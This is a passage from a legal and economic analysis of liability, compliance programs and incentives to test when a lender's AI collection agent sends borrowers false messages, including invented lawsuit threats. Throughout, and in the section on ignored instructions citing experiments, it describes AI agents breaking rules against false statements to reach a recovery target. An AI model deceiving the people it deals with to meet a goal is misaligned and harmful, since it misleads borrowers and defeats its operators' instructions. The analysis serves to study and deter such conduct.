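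Neither theory covers the leaked files, but the FTC could accuse the vendor of inadequate security under Section 5's ban on unfair practices, as it did in 2019 with InfoTrax, a company that stored customer data for direct-sales businesses. That claim would concern the vendor's own carelessness, such as shipping an agent with an unrestricted email tool. The developer did not choose the tools or hold the files.

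### Product liability

Developers may face larger costs from private injury suits. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. It has not traditionally applied to services, and software companies have argued that they sell services. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a suit against Character.AI by a woman whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her strict liability claim.

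Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) note in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the ruling treats the app as a product only to the extent that the alleged defect lies in its design, not in the ideas expressed in a conversation. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) nevertheless see courts moving from treating AI software as a service to treating it as a product.

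Many similar claims against OpenAI have been consolidated in California, where the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer whose own tests had shown the danger would find that defense harder to sustain.

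These suits give developers a reason to prevent physical and psychological injury, but probably not to prevent invented lawsuits, because US product liability, like the EU's new directive, generally does not cover purely financial losses.

### What the contracts say

If only the lender is fined, it will try to recover the cost from the vendor under their contract. Chang considers this the proper way to divide the cost, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with its customers. But standard terms usually leave most of the cost with the deployer.

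Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 business terms limited liability to roughly the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. Salesforce, which sells business agents under the name Agentforce, has used a similar cap. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to defend customers against claims that the models' output infringed someone's intellectual property, but made no comparable promise about regulatory penalties.

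Suppose the lender pays its vendor $400,000 a year, the vendor pays the developer $100,000, and a regulator fines the lender $3 million. Under terms like these, the lender could recover at most $400,000 from the vendor, and only by showing that the vendor broke a promise and that the fine was a direct loss. The lender would therefore bear at least $2.6 million. If the vendor paid the full $400,000, it could recover at most $100,000 from the developer and would bear the remaining $300,000, or the whole $400,000 if it recovered nothing. Large customers can often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, so the lender might recover more for the leak than for the lies.

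Contracts can also shift costs from the model developer to the vendor. OpenAI's terms required business customers to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from their own applications or from breaches of its policies. Since October 2025, those policies have prohibited customers from automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. If the vendor built its agent on an OpenAI model and let it settle repayment terms without human review, the vendor could have to cover OpenAI's costs from a borrower's lawsuit.

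The lender might be able to recover more than the cap if the vendor hid its test results. California does not let a company limit its liability for willful injury, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that this rule applies to caps on damages. A vendor that concealed the 2 percent result to close the sale may have committed fraud, in which case the cap would probably not protect it. The cap would still apply if the vendor had no warning.

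### Can anyone else pay the fine?

Courts may refuse to enforce even a generous indemnity. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court would not let an apartment company recover from its architect the cost of settling claims that its buildings were inaccessible to disabled people. The company had its own duty to comply, and full reimbursement would have weakened its incentive to do so. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017), another appeals court let a city seek money from a contractor to the extent that the contractor was at fault. That approach suits AI agents better because each company pays for its own mistakes. Neither case involved a fine, and courts are more reluctant to let companies pass on penalties than compensation.

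Regulators often prevent companies from transferring penalties to vendors. Settlements with the SEC and the CFPB routinely prohibit the company from seeking reimbursement of a civil penalty from anyone, including an insurer. The prohibition usually does not cover consumer refunds, so a lender could still ask its vendor to contribute to those.

Whether insurance can cover a fine depends on the state and the policy. California prohibits insurers from paying fines in criminal cases, or fines and restitution in consumer protection suits brought by the state. In 2006 the brokerage Bear Stearns agreed to pay the SEC $160 million in disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) and a $90 million penalty. Its successor, J.P. Morgan Securities, sought insurance coverage for $140 million of the disgorgement but not for the penalty. In 2021 New York's highest court held that the $140 million was not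 a "penalty" under the policies, because it reflected investors' losses and customers' profits. Cyber insurance policies often cover regulatory fines "where insurable by law", which leaves courts to decide whether a fine is insurable.

Insurers have also started to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some privacy violations. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. These exclusions mostly affect private claims, because they amend general liability policies, which rarely pay fines.

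The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that matters more to the lender. In policies that cover directors, officers and professional errors, it would remove coverage for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. A lender with that exclusion might have to pay its own lawyers throughout an FTC investigation, even if the FTC never obtained a penalty. Some specialist insurers now sell coverage for AI failures, and they have a reason to ask for test results before setting a price.

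### When the company at fault cannot pay

A vendor's indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay. If a startup with $1 million in assets promises to cover a lender's $3 million loss and then goes bankrupt, the lender becomes one of its unsecured creditors and still owes the regulator the same amount. A careful lender would ask for proof of insurance and check whether the policy excludes AI-related claims.

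If the lender goes bankrupt, the regulator can continue its case and obtain a judgment, but it has to collect through the bankruptcy court. In a liquidation, penalties rank behind the claims of ordinary creditors, so the regulator may receive nothing. The FTC also regularly suspends most of a payment when a company proves it cannot pay the full amount. The unpaid amount does not pass to the vendor or the developer. The regulator would have to prove a separate case against one of them, and it would probably have no case against a developer that had no warning.

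Regulators can sometimes pursue individuals instead. As Ferguson noted in the Rytr dissent, a corporate officer is liable under Section 5 if the officer had some knowledge of the practice and either took part in it or had authority to control it. A chief executive who read the borrowers' complaints and kept the agent running could meet that test.

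## Does a good compliance program excuse the company or reduce the penalty?

A compliance program is the policies, training, monitoring, testing and reporting that a company uses to prevent and detect violations. In the United States, a good program is rarely a defense, but it can reduce a criminal fine and help persuade prosecutors not to bring charges. Italy and Spain can excuse a company completely if it had a good program. A good program would not stop the FTC from getting an order under Section 5 against the lender's false messages.

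### When someone ignores the instructions

In Portland, Oregon, hotels, restaurants and their suppliers formed an association to attract conventions. It asked suppliers to contribute 1 percent of what they sold to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to favor suppliers that paid and buy less from those that didn't. This was an illegal boycott. One member, Western International Hotels, had a policy of choosing suppliers only on price, quality and service. Managers at its Portland hotel testified that they had twice told their purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. He threatened a supplier anyway because he was angry at its representative.

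In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld Western International's conviction under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. The court held that a company is liable under that act for what its agents do within the scope of their employment, even against company policy and express instructions. It reasoned that employees under pressure to make profits are unlikely to take general instructions to obey the law seriously, and that the company keeps the profits from any violation. The company could not escape liability by issuing instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

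Courts have not generally read that phrase to excuse a company with proper enforcement. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the Second Circuit refused to make prosecutors prove that a shipping company lacked an effective compliance program.

The reasoning in *Hilton Hotels* fits an AI agent that violates its written instructions. Suppose the lender's instructions included "never make false statements" next to the recovery target. Experiments by Okamoto and colleagues showed that models often break such a rule when following it makes their goal harder to reach. The lender could also have enforced its rule better than the hotel could. It could have tested the agent in hundreds of simulated negotiations, blocked messages that mentioned lawsuits and read a sample of messages every day.

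However, *Hilton Hotels* concerned a human who knew he was making a threat, under a statute that did not require specific intent. A prosecutor therefore can't use the case to supply the intent missing from a fraud charge over the first day's messages. The case matters more in the fourth week, because if the team leader commits an offense by leaving the agent running, the lender cannot use its policy against false threats as a defense.

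*AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) predicts that true gaps in liability will be rare, because harm from AI usually follows from a company's failures in design, testing, deployment or supervision. The two exceptions are offenses that require knowledge or intent that nobody had, and unforeseeable harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, a company with a good compliance program would try to show that its case falls under the second exception.

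### American laws that make care a defense

A few statutes excuse a careful company. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a debt collector can avoid liability by proving that a violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, even though the collector maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that this defense does not cover a collector's misunderstanding of the act.

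The act mostly applies to companies that collect debts owed to others, so it would not normally cover a lender collecting its own loans. But if the lender sent its overdue accounts to an outside collector that used the same agent, the collector's testing could decide the case. The collector would have a plausible defense if it had tested the agent on fictional borrowers and blocked unapproved references to court action, and a weaker one if it had just trusted the vendor.

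The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, includes a defense written specifically for AI. The Act prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, infringe constitutional rights, or encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans systems intended to produce certain unlawful sexual material. Unequal effects alone do not prove intent to discriminate. Only the state attorney general can enforce these bans, and a company has 60 days after receiving notice to correct a violation. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected but did not, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be corrected.

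A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback from users or other companies, or through testing, including red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows the National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative AI risk framework or another recognized framework. A separate defense, which mainly helps vendors and developers, protects a company when someone else uses its system for a prohibited purpose.

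These defenses remove a reason to avoid testing, but they add little for a careful lender because the bans already require intent. If the agent offered Hispanic borrowers worse terms and nobody intended it to, the lender would not have broken the act. None of the bans covers invented lawsuits, and the testing defense does not extend to the state's laws on deception and debt collection. Unlike the federal privilege for lenders' self-tests, the defense does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds. But a lender that found a violation and let it continue would have trouble convincing a court that the defense covered what happened afterward.

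Colorado's 2024 AI act would have made testing more valuable. It required developers and deployers of AI for lending, hiring and other important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended discrimination. A company would have had a defense if it found a violation through feedback, red-team testing or internal review, cured it, and followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the act until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law that applies from January 2027. The new law concentrates on notices, explanations and human review, and drops the duty of reasonable care that made the defense useful.

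### What counts as an effective program

When a federal court convicts a company, the judge must use the Sentencing Guidelines to calculate a recommended fine range but does not have to follow it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) requires an effective program to meet seven minimum conditions. The right-hand column of this table shows what each could mean for the lender's agent.

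| Condition in section 8B2.1 | A possible equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|
| Standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime | The software blocks any mention of court action unless the lender has filed a case |
| Oversight by the board, with a senior person in charge | A named executive reports to the board on the agent's violations |
| Reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority | The lender does not put anyone with a history of abusive collection in charge of the agent |
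| Training | Collection staff learn what the agent tends to get wrong |
| Monitoring, periodic evaluation and a confidential way to report problems | Staff read samples of messages, retest the agent and can report complaints safely |
| Incentives and discipline | Bonuses do not depend on recovery alone, and supervisors who ignore warnings face consequences |
| A reasonable response after an offense | The lender stops the agent, repays borrowers, repairs the fault and tests again |

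The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust the program to them. Under the commentary, for example, a company whose salespeople have flexibility in how they describe a product must have procedures against fraud. An AI agent that writes its own messages has at least as much flexibility. Failure to follow industry practice or applicable regulations counts against a program, so the amount of testing expected of a lender should rise as more lenders test their agents.

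The program has to be generally effective at preventing and detecting crime, so one failure does not prove that it was ineffective. A program could still qualify if the agent passed serious trials and then lied in an unusual situation. A small company can use simpler procedures than a large one. The guidelines also encourage large companies to promote good programs among the small companies they do business with, which could include a startup that sells agents.

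### How much the program is worth

A company's base fine is the highest of a figure from a table, its gain from the offense, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) raised the table's figures to reflect inflation for offenses committed on or after November 1, 2026. The table's figure for offense level 27 is now $10 million. A wire fraud that cost ten or more victims $5 million to $15 million in total would typically reach that level. Resch's *U.S. Sentencing Commission* (2026) lists seven amendments, none of which concerns the credit for a compliance program.

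The judge multiplies the base fine by two numbers that depend on a culpability score. Every company starts with 5 points, which gives multipliers of 1 and 2. An effective program takes off 3 points, and the multipliers at a score of 2 are 0.4 and 0.8. A company can also lose points for cooperating or reporting itself. With a base fine of $10 million, and no aggravating factors, the ranges are:

| What the company did | Score | Recommended fine |
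|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 3 | $6–12 million |
| Had an effective program | 2 | $4–8 million |
| Had an effective program, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Reported itself promptly, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, without a program | 0 | $0.5–2 million |

The program reduces the fine by 60 percent if the company does nothing else. But a company that reports itself can reach the lowest range without a program, and adding one would not lower the multipliers further, though a judge can still consider a score below zero when choosing a fine within the range. A program may also allow the company to find the offense before the government does, which prompt self-reporting usually requires. The discount applies only to the fine, so the company must still repay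 its victims and give up any remaining profit.

This formula covers fraud, bribery, antitrust, money laundering and many tax crimes, but not environmental crimes. It applies only to felonies and the most serious class of misdemeanors, so it would not reduce a civil penalty sought by the FTC. A judge could still consider the lender's compliance program when assessing the lender's culpability.

### How the lender could lose the credit

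The lender would lose the credit if it learned of an offense and unreasonably delayed reporting it. It would normally lose it too if a senior executive took part in the offense, condoned it or was "willfully ignorant" of it. The guidelines define willful ignorance much more broadly than the Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech*. An executive is willfully ignorant if the circumstances would have led a reasonable person to investigate and the executive didn't, even if the executive took no deliberate step to avoid the truth.

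An exception applies to companies whose programs work despite an executive's involvement in the offense. The compliance staff must report directly to the board or one of its committees, and no one on that staff may have been involved. The program must have detected the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly.

A less senior employee's involvement can also increase the fine. The guidelines' category of "substantial authority personnel" includes sales managers and people who can negotiate prices, and it might include the team leader who supervised the agent. If so, and if the team leader condoned an offense, the judge would presume that the program was ineffective, though the lender could rebut this. The score would also rise by 2 points if the lender had at least 50 employees. A score of 7 would mean a fine of $14–28 million instead of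 $4–8 million.

A human negotiator with the AI agent's freedom to set repayment terms might also count as "substantial authority personnel." But the guidelines define both that term and "agent" as individuals, so the AI agent's own part in the offense would not add points to the lender's culpability score. A lender that replaced its human negotiators with software could therefore get a lower score for the same conduct, assuming a prosecutor could convict the lender.

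### Persuading prosecutors not to charge

Prosecutors also consider the program when they decide whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask whether a program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources, and whether it works in practice. In September 2024, the department added questions about AI use, both in the company's business and in the compliance program itself. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) still based its advice to companies on that version in March 2026.

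The department wants to know whether a company has assessed how AI could affect its compliance with criminal law, and whether it monitors and tests the technology. Prosecutors may ask what standard of human decision-making the company uses to judge the AI, and how quickly it can find and correct bad decisions. The lender could answer the last question with a length of time. It might catch a lie the AI tells often within a day if staff read a sample of messages every morning, but it could take weeks if it waits for complaints.

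Some questions in the guidance that are not specific to AI are just as relevant. Prosecutors may ask whether employees can meet commercial targets lawfully, and the same question applies to the agent's recovery target. They may also ask whether the company spends much more on technology to find business than to detect misconduct. For outside suppliers, they consider whether the company had a right to audit them and whether it ever did. The guidance is not a checklist, and a company with good answers can still face charges.

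Self-reporting offers a more definite benefit. On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department adopted its first enforcement policy covering all its criminal cases except antitrust, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) sets out the conditions for a declination, or decision not to prosecute. The company must report the conduct to the department, cooperate fully and correct the problem in good time. There must be no aggravating circumstances, such as serious or widespread misconduct or a previous similar offense.

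The lender would not meet the department's conditions if it discovered the team leader's decision and reported it only to a regulator such as the FTC. Even if it reported the decision to the department, the FTC or a state attorney general could still bring a civil case.

A declination still has consequences for the company. Under an earlier U.S. Department of Justice policy, which the new one largely follows, the company had to give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims, and the department published the decision. According to McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy*, a company that narrowly misses the conditions for a declination will normally get a non-prosecution agreement. A company could miss them because the government already knew about the conduct or because it waited too long to report it.

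Balt was the first company to benefit from the Justice Department's new corporate enforcement policy, in a foreign bribery case. *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* points out that earlier policies already covered such cases, so Balt's case gives little indication of how prosecutors will apply the new policy to other crimes.

A company whose employees did nothing criminal may not need a declination. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, report that two senior officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. One official also opposed holding companies liable for knowledge scattered among employees. Under that approach, prosecutors would probably not charge the lender for the first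 day of false messages, with or without a compliance program. But the officials allowed for exceptions, and a later administration could reverse the approach before the deadline for bringing charges.

### Exemptions in Italy and Spain

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 offers companies a full exemption. If a senior manager commits an offense, the company must prove four things:

- Its management had adopted and effectively implemented a suitable prevention program before the offense.
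- A body with independent powers supervised the program.
- That body did its job adequately.
- The manager committed the offense by fraudulently evading the program.

When a more junior employee commits the offense, the company is exempt if it had effectively implemented a suitable program beforehand. Adopting a program after the offense but before trial can reduce the fine.

Spain introduced a similar exemption in 2015, in Article 31 bis of its Criminal Code. A company that can prove only some of the conditions may get a lighter penalty. Spanish law also requires companies to review their programs periodically and change them after serious violations or significant changes in the business. Replacing human debt collectors with an AI agent would surely count as a significant change, so a program written for human collectors would probably not protect the lender.

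These exemptions cover criminal liability, and both countries limit corporate liability to certain offenses. Spain's list includes fraud. Italy's includes breaking into computers and defrauding public bodies, but not ordinary fraud against private individuals. If someone deliberately used the agent to cheat borrowers, the lender could therefore need the exemption in Spain, but the Italian decree would not apply.

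In both countries, a company's liability also starts with an offense by a person. Italian prosecutors can proceed against a company without identifying the offender, but they still need evidence that somebody committed the offense. If the AI agent sent the false messages without any person committing an offense, the lender might escape liability before a court considered its compliance program. If the team leader deliberately kept the messages going, the outcome could depend on whether the lender had ways to detect such a decision and act on it.

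### Smaller fines elsewhere in the EU

In Germany, a compliance program can reduce a fine. In a 2017 tax evasion case connected with the sale of howitzers to Greece, the Federal Court of Justice held that judges setting a company's fine should consider whether it had an efficient system for preventing violations. They can also consider improvements the company made after the investigation began.

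A compliance program can prevent liability under section 130, the German offense of poor supervision. If the lender's managers tested the agent properly, limited its permissions and monitored its messages, they may not have committed that offense. The same program would only reduce the fine if a manager had personally ordered the false messages.

Under the GDPR, too, good precautions can show that the lender was not negligent. If the authority finds fault, Article 83 requires it to consider the company's technical and organizational measures when setting the fine, along with its cooperation and its efforts to limit the damage. But under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, technical and organizational measures justify leniency only when a company has gone beyond its legal obligations. A lender that did only the minimum testing needed to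 secure its customers' files should not expect a lower fine for it.

Article 99 of the AI Act contains a similar list. Authorities must consider the measures a company took, how the authorities learned of the violation and whether the company reported it. For developers of general-purpose models, the Commission must also consider commitments made under a code of practice. The act already requires vendors to test high-risk systems, so authorities might follow the data protection board and reward only testing that goes beyond that requirement.

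EU competition law is harsher. The European Commission does not reduce a fine because a company had a compliance program, and in 2013 the EU's Court of Justice refused to give the elevator maker Schindler credit for one. The Commission reasons that a successful program already benefits the company by preventing the violation and the fine. This makes some sense for cartels, where the first company to report can get full immunity. But it would be a poor rule for AI agents, which can occasionally break the law even after good testing. Germany has allowed credit for compliance programs in its own antitrust cases since 2021.

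### Do these rewards change what companies do?

Very few convicted companies have received the American sentencing credit. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations from fiscal year 1992 through 2021, and only 11 received a lower culpability score for an effective compliance program. In the same period, 89.6 percent of sentenced organizations had no program. The fine formula does not cover environmental offenses, which made up about 24 percent of the offenses.

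These figures could mean that good programs prevent crimes, that prosecutors rarely charge companies that have them, or that judges are hard to convince. The data leave out every company that avoided conviction, so they can't show which explanations are correct. But they do suggest that few companies should build a program mainly to earn the three points.

Studies of compliance programs have produced mixed results. In 2009 Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen published a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about compliance with competition and consumer law. Formal compliance systems made some difference to how well companies managed compliance in practice, but managers' values and companies' resources also mattered. The companies reported their own behavior, so the survey did not directly measure how often they broke the law.

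Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, tested one part of these programs by contacting the internal reporting hotlines of nearly 250 companies. In his study, published in 2020, about a fifth of the hotlines had problems that could prevent someone from making a report. Those companies could have described their hotlines to a prosecutor without realizing that employees had trouble using them.

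Another 2020 study, by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, used records from a large provider of hotline systems. Companies whose employees used the systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements over the next three years. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, a measure of how much companies typically vary, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlement costs. Well-managed companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the hotlines did not necessarily cause the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low number of complaints as proof that a program works.

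The closest evidence on rewarding companies for finding their own violations comes from environmental law. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that discover, report and correct violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that companies mostly used this policy to report minor violations, often failures to file or keep records, and less often reported actual pollution. A lender with a similar incentive might report that its agent had left out a required disclosure, but keep quiet about lawsuits the agent had invented that brought in money.

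None of these studies looked at AI agents, but a company could also build a program for them that exists mainly on paper. It could write a policy on responsible AI, add "obey the law" to the agent's instructions, and test the agent only in situations where it had no reason to lie. An investigator could test the agent itself, an advantage that a training course or a hotline doesn't offer. If the lender kept the version of the agent that it launched, along with its instructions and settings, the investigator could give the agent a recovery target and a set of fictional borrowers and count the false threats it made.

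## Which allocation of liability gives the strongest reason to test before deployment?

A company has a financial reason to test its agent if the test costs less than it saves in expected penalties. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability of a violation and the probability that an enforcer detects it. In a simple model based on this idea, the best rule penalizes every violation but sets a much lower penalty for companies that tested. A rule that charges every violator the same amount can discourage testing, however large the amount is.

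### When testing pays

The lender should test if:

cost of testing < (v₀ × d₀ × F₀) − (v₁ × d₁ × F₁)

Here v is the probability of a violation, d is the probability of detection and F is the penalty. The subscript 0 stands for a lender that has not tested its agent, and 1 for a lender that has.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the untested agent has a 10 percent chance of a serious violation, such as several weeks of invented lawsuits, which would cause $20 million of harm. Testing the agent and repairing the faults costs $0.5 million and cuts the chance to 4 percent. Society should want this test because it spends $0.5 million to reduce expected harm by $1.2 million, from $2.0 million to $0.8 million.

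The lender's own saving from testing depends on the penalty. If an enforcer detects only one violation in four, a penalty equal to the $20 million harm is too low, because the lender expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes. The standard correction is to divide the harm by the probability of detection, which gives a penalty of $80 million. An untested lender then expects to pay 10% × 25% × $80 million, or $2.0 million. If testing has no effect on detection, a lender that tests expects to pay $0.8 million in penalties and $0.5 million for the test. The total of $1.3 million is less than $2.0 million, so the lender would choose to test.

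### How test records can change the answer

Testing probably makes detection more likely, because an enforcer can usually obtain the results. Suppose the test records raise the probability of detection from 25 to 75 percent. A lender that tests now expects to pay 4% × 75% × $80 million, or $2.4 million, plus $0.5 million for the test. That total of $2.9 million is more than the $2.0 million it still expects to pay without testing, so the lender does not test.

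A higher penalty further weakens the incentive to test. At $160 million, testing costs $5.3 million, compared with $4.0 million for not testing. Even a free test would not be worthwhile, because testing triples the chance of detection but reduces violations by only 60 percent.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified this problem in employee monitoring, which can raise a company's expected penalties by exposing more violations. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates it with a company where five employees break the law and the government detects one violation in five. If the company monitors its staff, only three break the law, but the government detects half the violations. The expected number of penalties rises from 1 to 1.5, so increasing the size of the penalty can't make monitoring worthwhile.

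Their employees behave better because they fear getting caught, while the lender's agent behaves better because engineers repair it. A repair could prevent more violations because it applies to every conversation. If testing cut the chance of a violation to 1 percent instead of 4, testing would cost the lender $1.1 million in total, and the lender would test even with a fixed penalty of $80 million. In this example, the perverse effect disappears once testing brings the chance below 2.5 percent.

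A fixed penalty also encourages some precautions more than others. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make violations harder without affecting detection, from policing measures, which make detection more likely. A filter that blocks any mention of a lawsuit is mostly preventive. If it cost $0.5 million and cut the chance of a violation to 4 percent without creating new evidence, the lender would buy it. It would refuse an equally effective program of trials because trials create evidence. Strict liability can therefore produce agents with many restrictions and few test records. This is better than no precautions, but the lender can't be sure the restrictions work.

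### Lower penalties for companies that test

Arlen and Kraakman propose a "composite" regime, in which a company pays for every detected violation but pays much more if it failed to monitor, investigate or report properly. For a company that did all three properly, the penalty is the harm divided by the higher probability of detection. In the lender's case, that is $20 million divided by 75 percent, or about $26.7 million. A lender that did not test still faces $80 million.

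A lender that tests now expects to pay $0.8 million in penalties and $0.5 million for the test. This $1.3 million total is less than the $2.0 million it would pay without testing, so it tests. In both cases, the lender's total equals the cost to society, including the harm.

A smaller discount would also lead the lender to test, as long as it cut the penalty by more than 37.5 percent, to below $50 million. The 60 percent reduction that US sentencing rules can give for an effective compliance program would be enough, but it does not apply to civil penalties.

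The lender also profits when its agent lies, which weakens its reason to test. If the lender could keep $5 million in revenue from the violation, testing would reduce its expected revenue by $0.3 million. It would still test under the composite regime, but the gain from testing would shrink from $0.7 million to $0.4 million.

A discount may also reward a test that finds almost nothing. Suppose a token trial costs $0.1 million, cuts the chance of a violation only to 9 percent and earns the full discount. If the trial leaves good records, the lender expects to pay $1.9 million in total, so it prefers the real test. If the trial leaves no records and the chance of detection stays at 25 percent, the expected total is $0.7 million, so the lender prefers the token trial. An enforcer should therefore give the discount only to companies that can produce their test records.

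Getting the lender to report a violation may require a larger gap between the penalties for reporting and concealing it. Suppose the lender discovers the false messages after launch and would pay $26.7 million if it reported them. If it stays silent, it has a 25 percent chance of being caught and paying the full $80 million penalty for concealment, so its expected penalty is $20 million. Silence is cheaper unless the penalty for concealment exceeds about $107 million. Arlen and Kraakman therefore treat reporting as a separate condition that the penalties must satisfy.

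Keeping test results privileged would also encourage testing. Detection would stay at 25 percent, so the lender would test even with a fixed $80 million penalty. But enforcers would miss three-quarters of the violations that testing failed to prevent, and borrowers would be less likely to get refunds. The discount encourages the same test while leaving the evidence available to enforcers.

### Four rules for the same lender

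The table compares the lender's expected costs under four rules. For negligence, it assumes a court would accept the $0.5 million test as reasonable care. For knowledge-based liability, it assumes an enforcer cannot prove what an untested lender knew.

| Rule | Cost without testing | Cost with testing | Does the lender test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with a fixed $80 million penalty | $2.0 million | $2.9 million | No |
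| Negligence, with an $80 million penalty for a lender that did not test | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Knowledge-based liability with an $80 million penalty | $0 | $0.5–2.9 million | No |
| Strict liability with a reduced penalty for testing | $2.0 million | $1.3 million | Yes |

Knowledge-based liability gives the weakest reason to test, because a lender that never tests pays nothing. A lender that tests pays at least for the test. If it repairs every fault it finds and does not know about those that remain, it pays nothing more. If the test shows exactly which faults remain, every later violation is a knowing one, and the lender is liable for it. The doctrines of willful blindness and implied knowledge reduce the untested lender's advantage, but even if courts always treated that lender as knowing, its expected cost would rise only to $2.0 million, as under strict liability.

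Negligence gives the lender the largest saving from testing, $1.5 million, but a careful lender pays nothing for the harm that remains. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates the problem with taxi drivers. Careful drivers still sometimes hit pedestrians, and under a negligence rule they don't pay for those accidents. Fares don't include that cost, so people take too many taxis and there are too many accidents. Under strict liability, fares rise and people take fewer taxis.

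Liability also affects whether the lender uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent would save it $1.0 million compared with human collectors, who would cause no comparable harm. Under negligence, the lender spends $0.5 million on testing and still saves $0.5 million, so it launches the agent. But the tested agent still causes $0.8 million of expected harm, so society loses $0.3 million. If the lender had to pay for that harm, it would keep its human collectors.

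Negligence also depends more heavily than strict liability does on whether the court can recognize a good test. If the court accepts the token trial, the lender spends $0.1 million, avoids all liability and has no reason to do more. Under strict liability with a discount, it still pays for violations the trial missed. This is a good argument for letting testing reduce the penalty without making it a complete defense. Arlen herself opposes a complete compliance defense, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

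Shavell's comparison assumes that companies care only about average costs and that running the legal system is free. But enforcers applying a discount must judge the quality of testing in every case, as they would under negligence, and also calculate a penalty for companies that tested well. Arlen and Kraakman describe a version that avoids that judgment, in which the court divides the harm by the actual probability of detection. This gives the lender the same penalties of $80 million and $26.7 million, but the court would need a reliable estimate of that probability, which it will rarely have.

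### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Some tests are worthwhile only for a company that serves many customers. Suppose the developer could spend $5 million on a test that cuts the chance of a violation by 3 percentage points in each of 100 deployments the size of the lender's. The test would prevent $60 million of expected harm, but only $0.6 million at each deployment, so no single deployer would pay for it. Nine deployers together could justify the cost, but each would prefer to let others pay, so the test may never happen if only deployers face penalties.

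If only the developer paid for violations, the lender would have no financial reason to test the agent, even though only the lender can test it with the lender's own files, permissions and recovery target.

Dividing the penalty can give both companies a reason to test. Suppose the developer's test removes 30 percent of violations and the lender's removes 60 percent, whether or not the other company tests. If both test, the chance of a violation falls to 2.8 percent. Suppose also that expected penalties equal the expected harm, and that the developer pays 30 percent and the lender 70 percent:

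- The developer's test reduces the chance from 4 to 2.8 percent at lenders that already test. This prevents $24 million of harm across 100 deployments and saves the developer $7.2 million, which is more than the $5 million cost.
- The lender's test reduces the chance from 7 to 2.8 percent. This prevents $0.84 million of harm and saves the lender about $0.59 million, slightly more than the $0.5 million cost.

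The division of liability has to be fairly accurate. The developer would stop testing if its share fell below about 21 percent, and the lender would stop if the developer's share rose above about 40 percent. No authority could calculate these limits precisely for a real agent.

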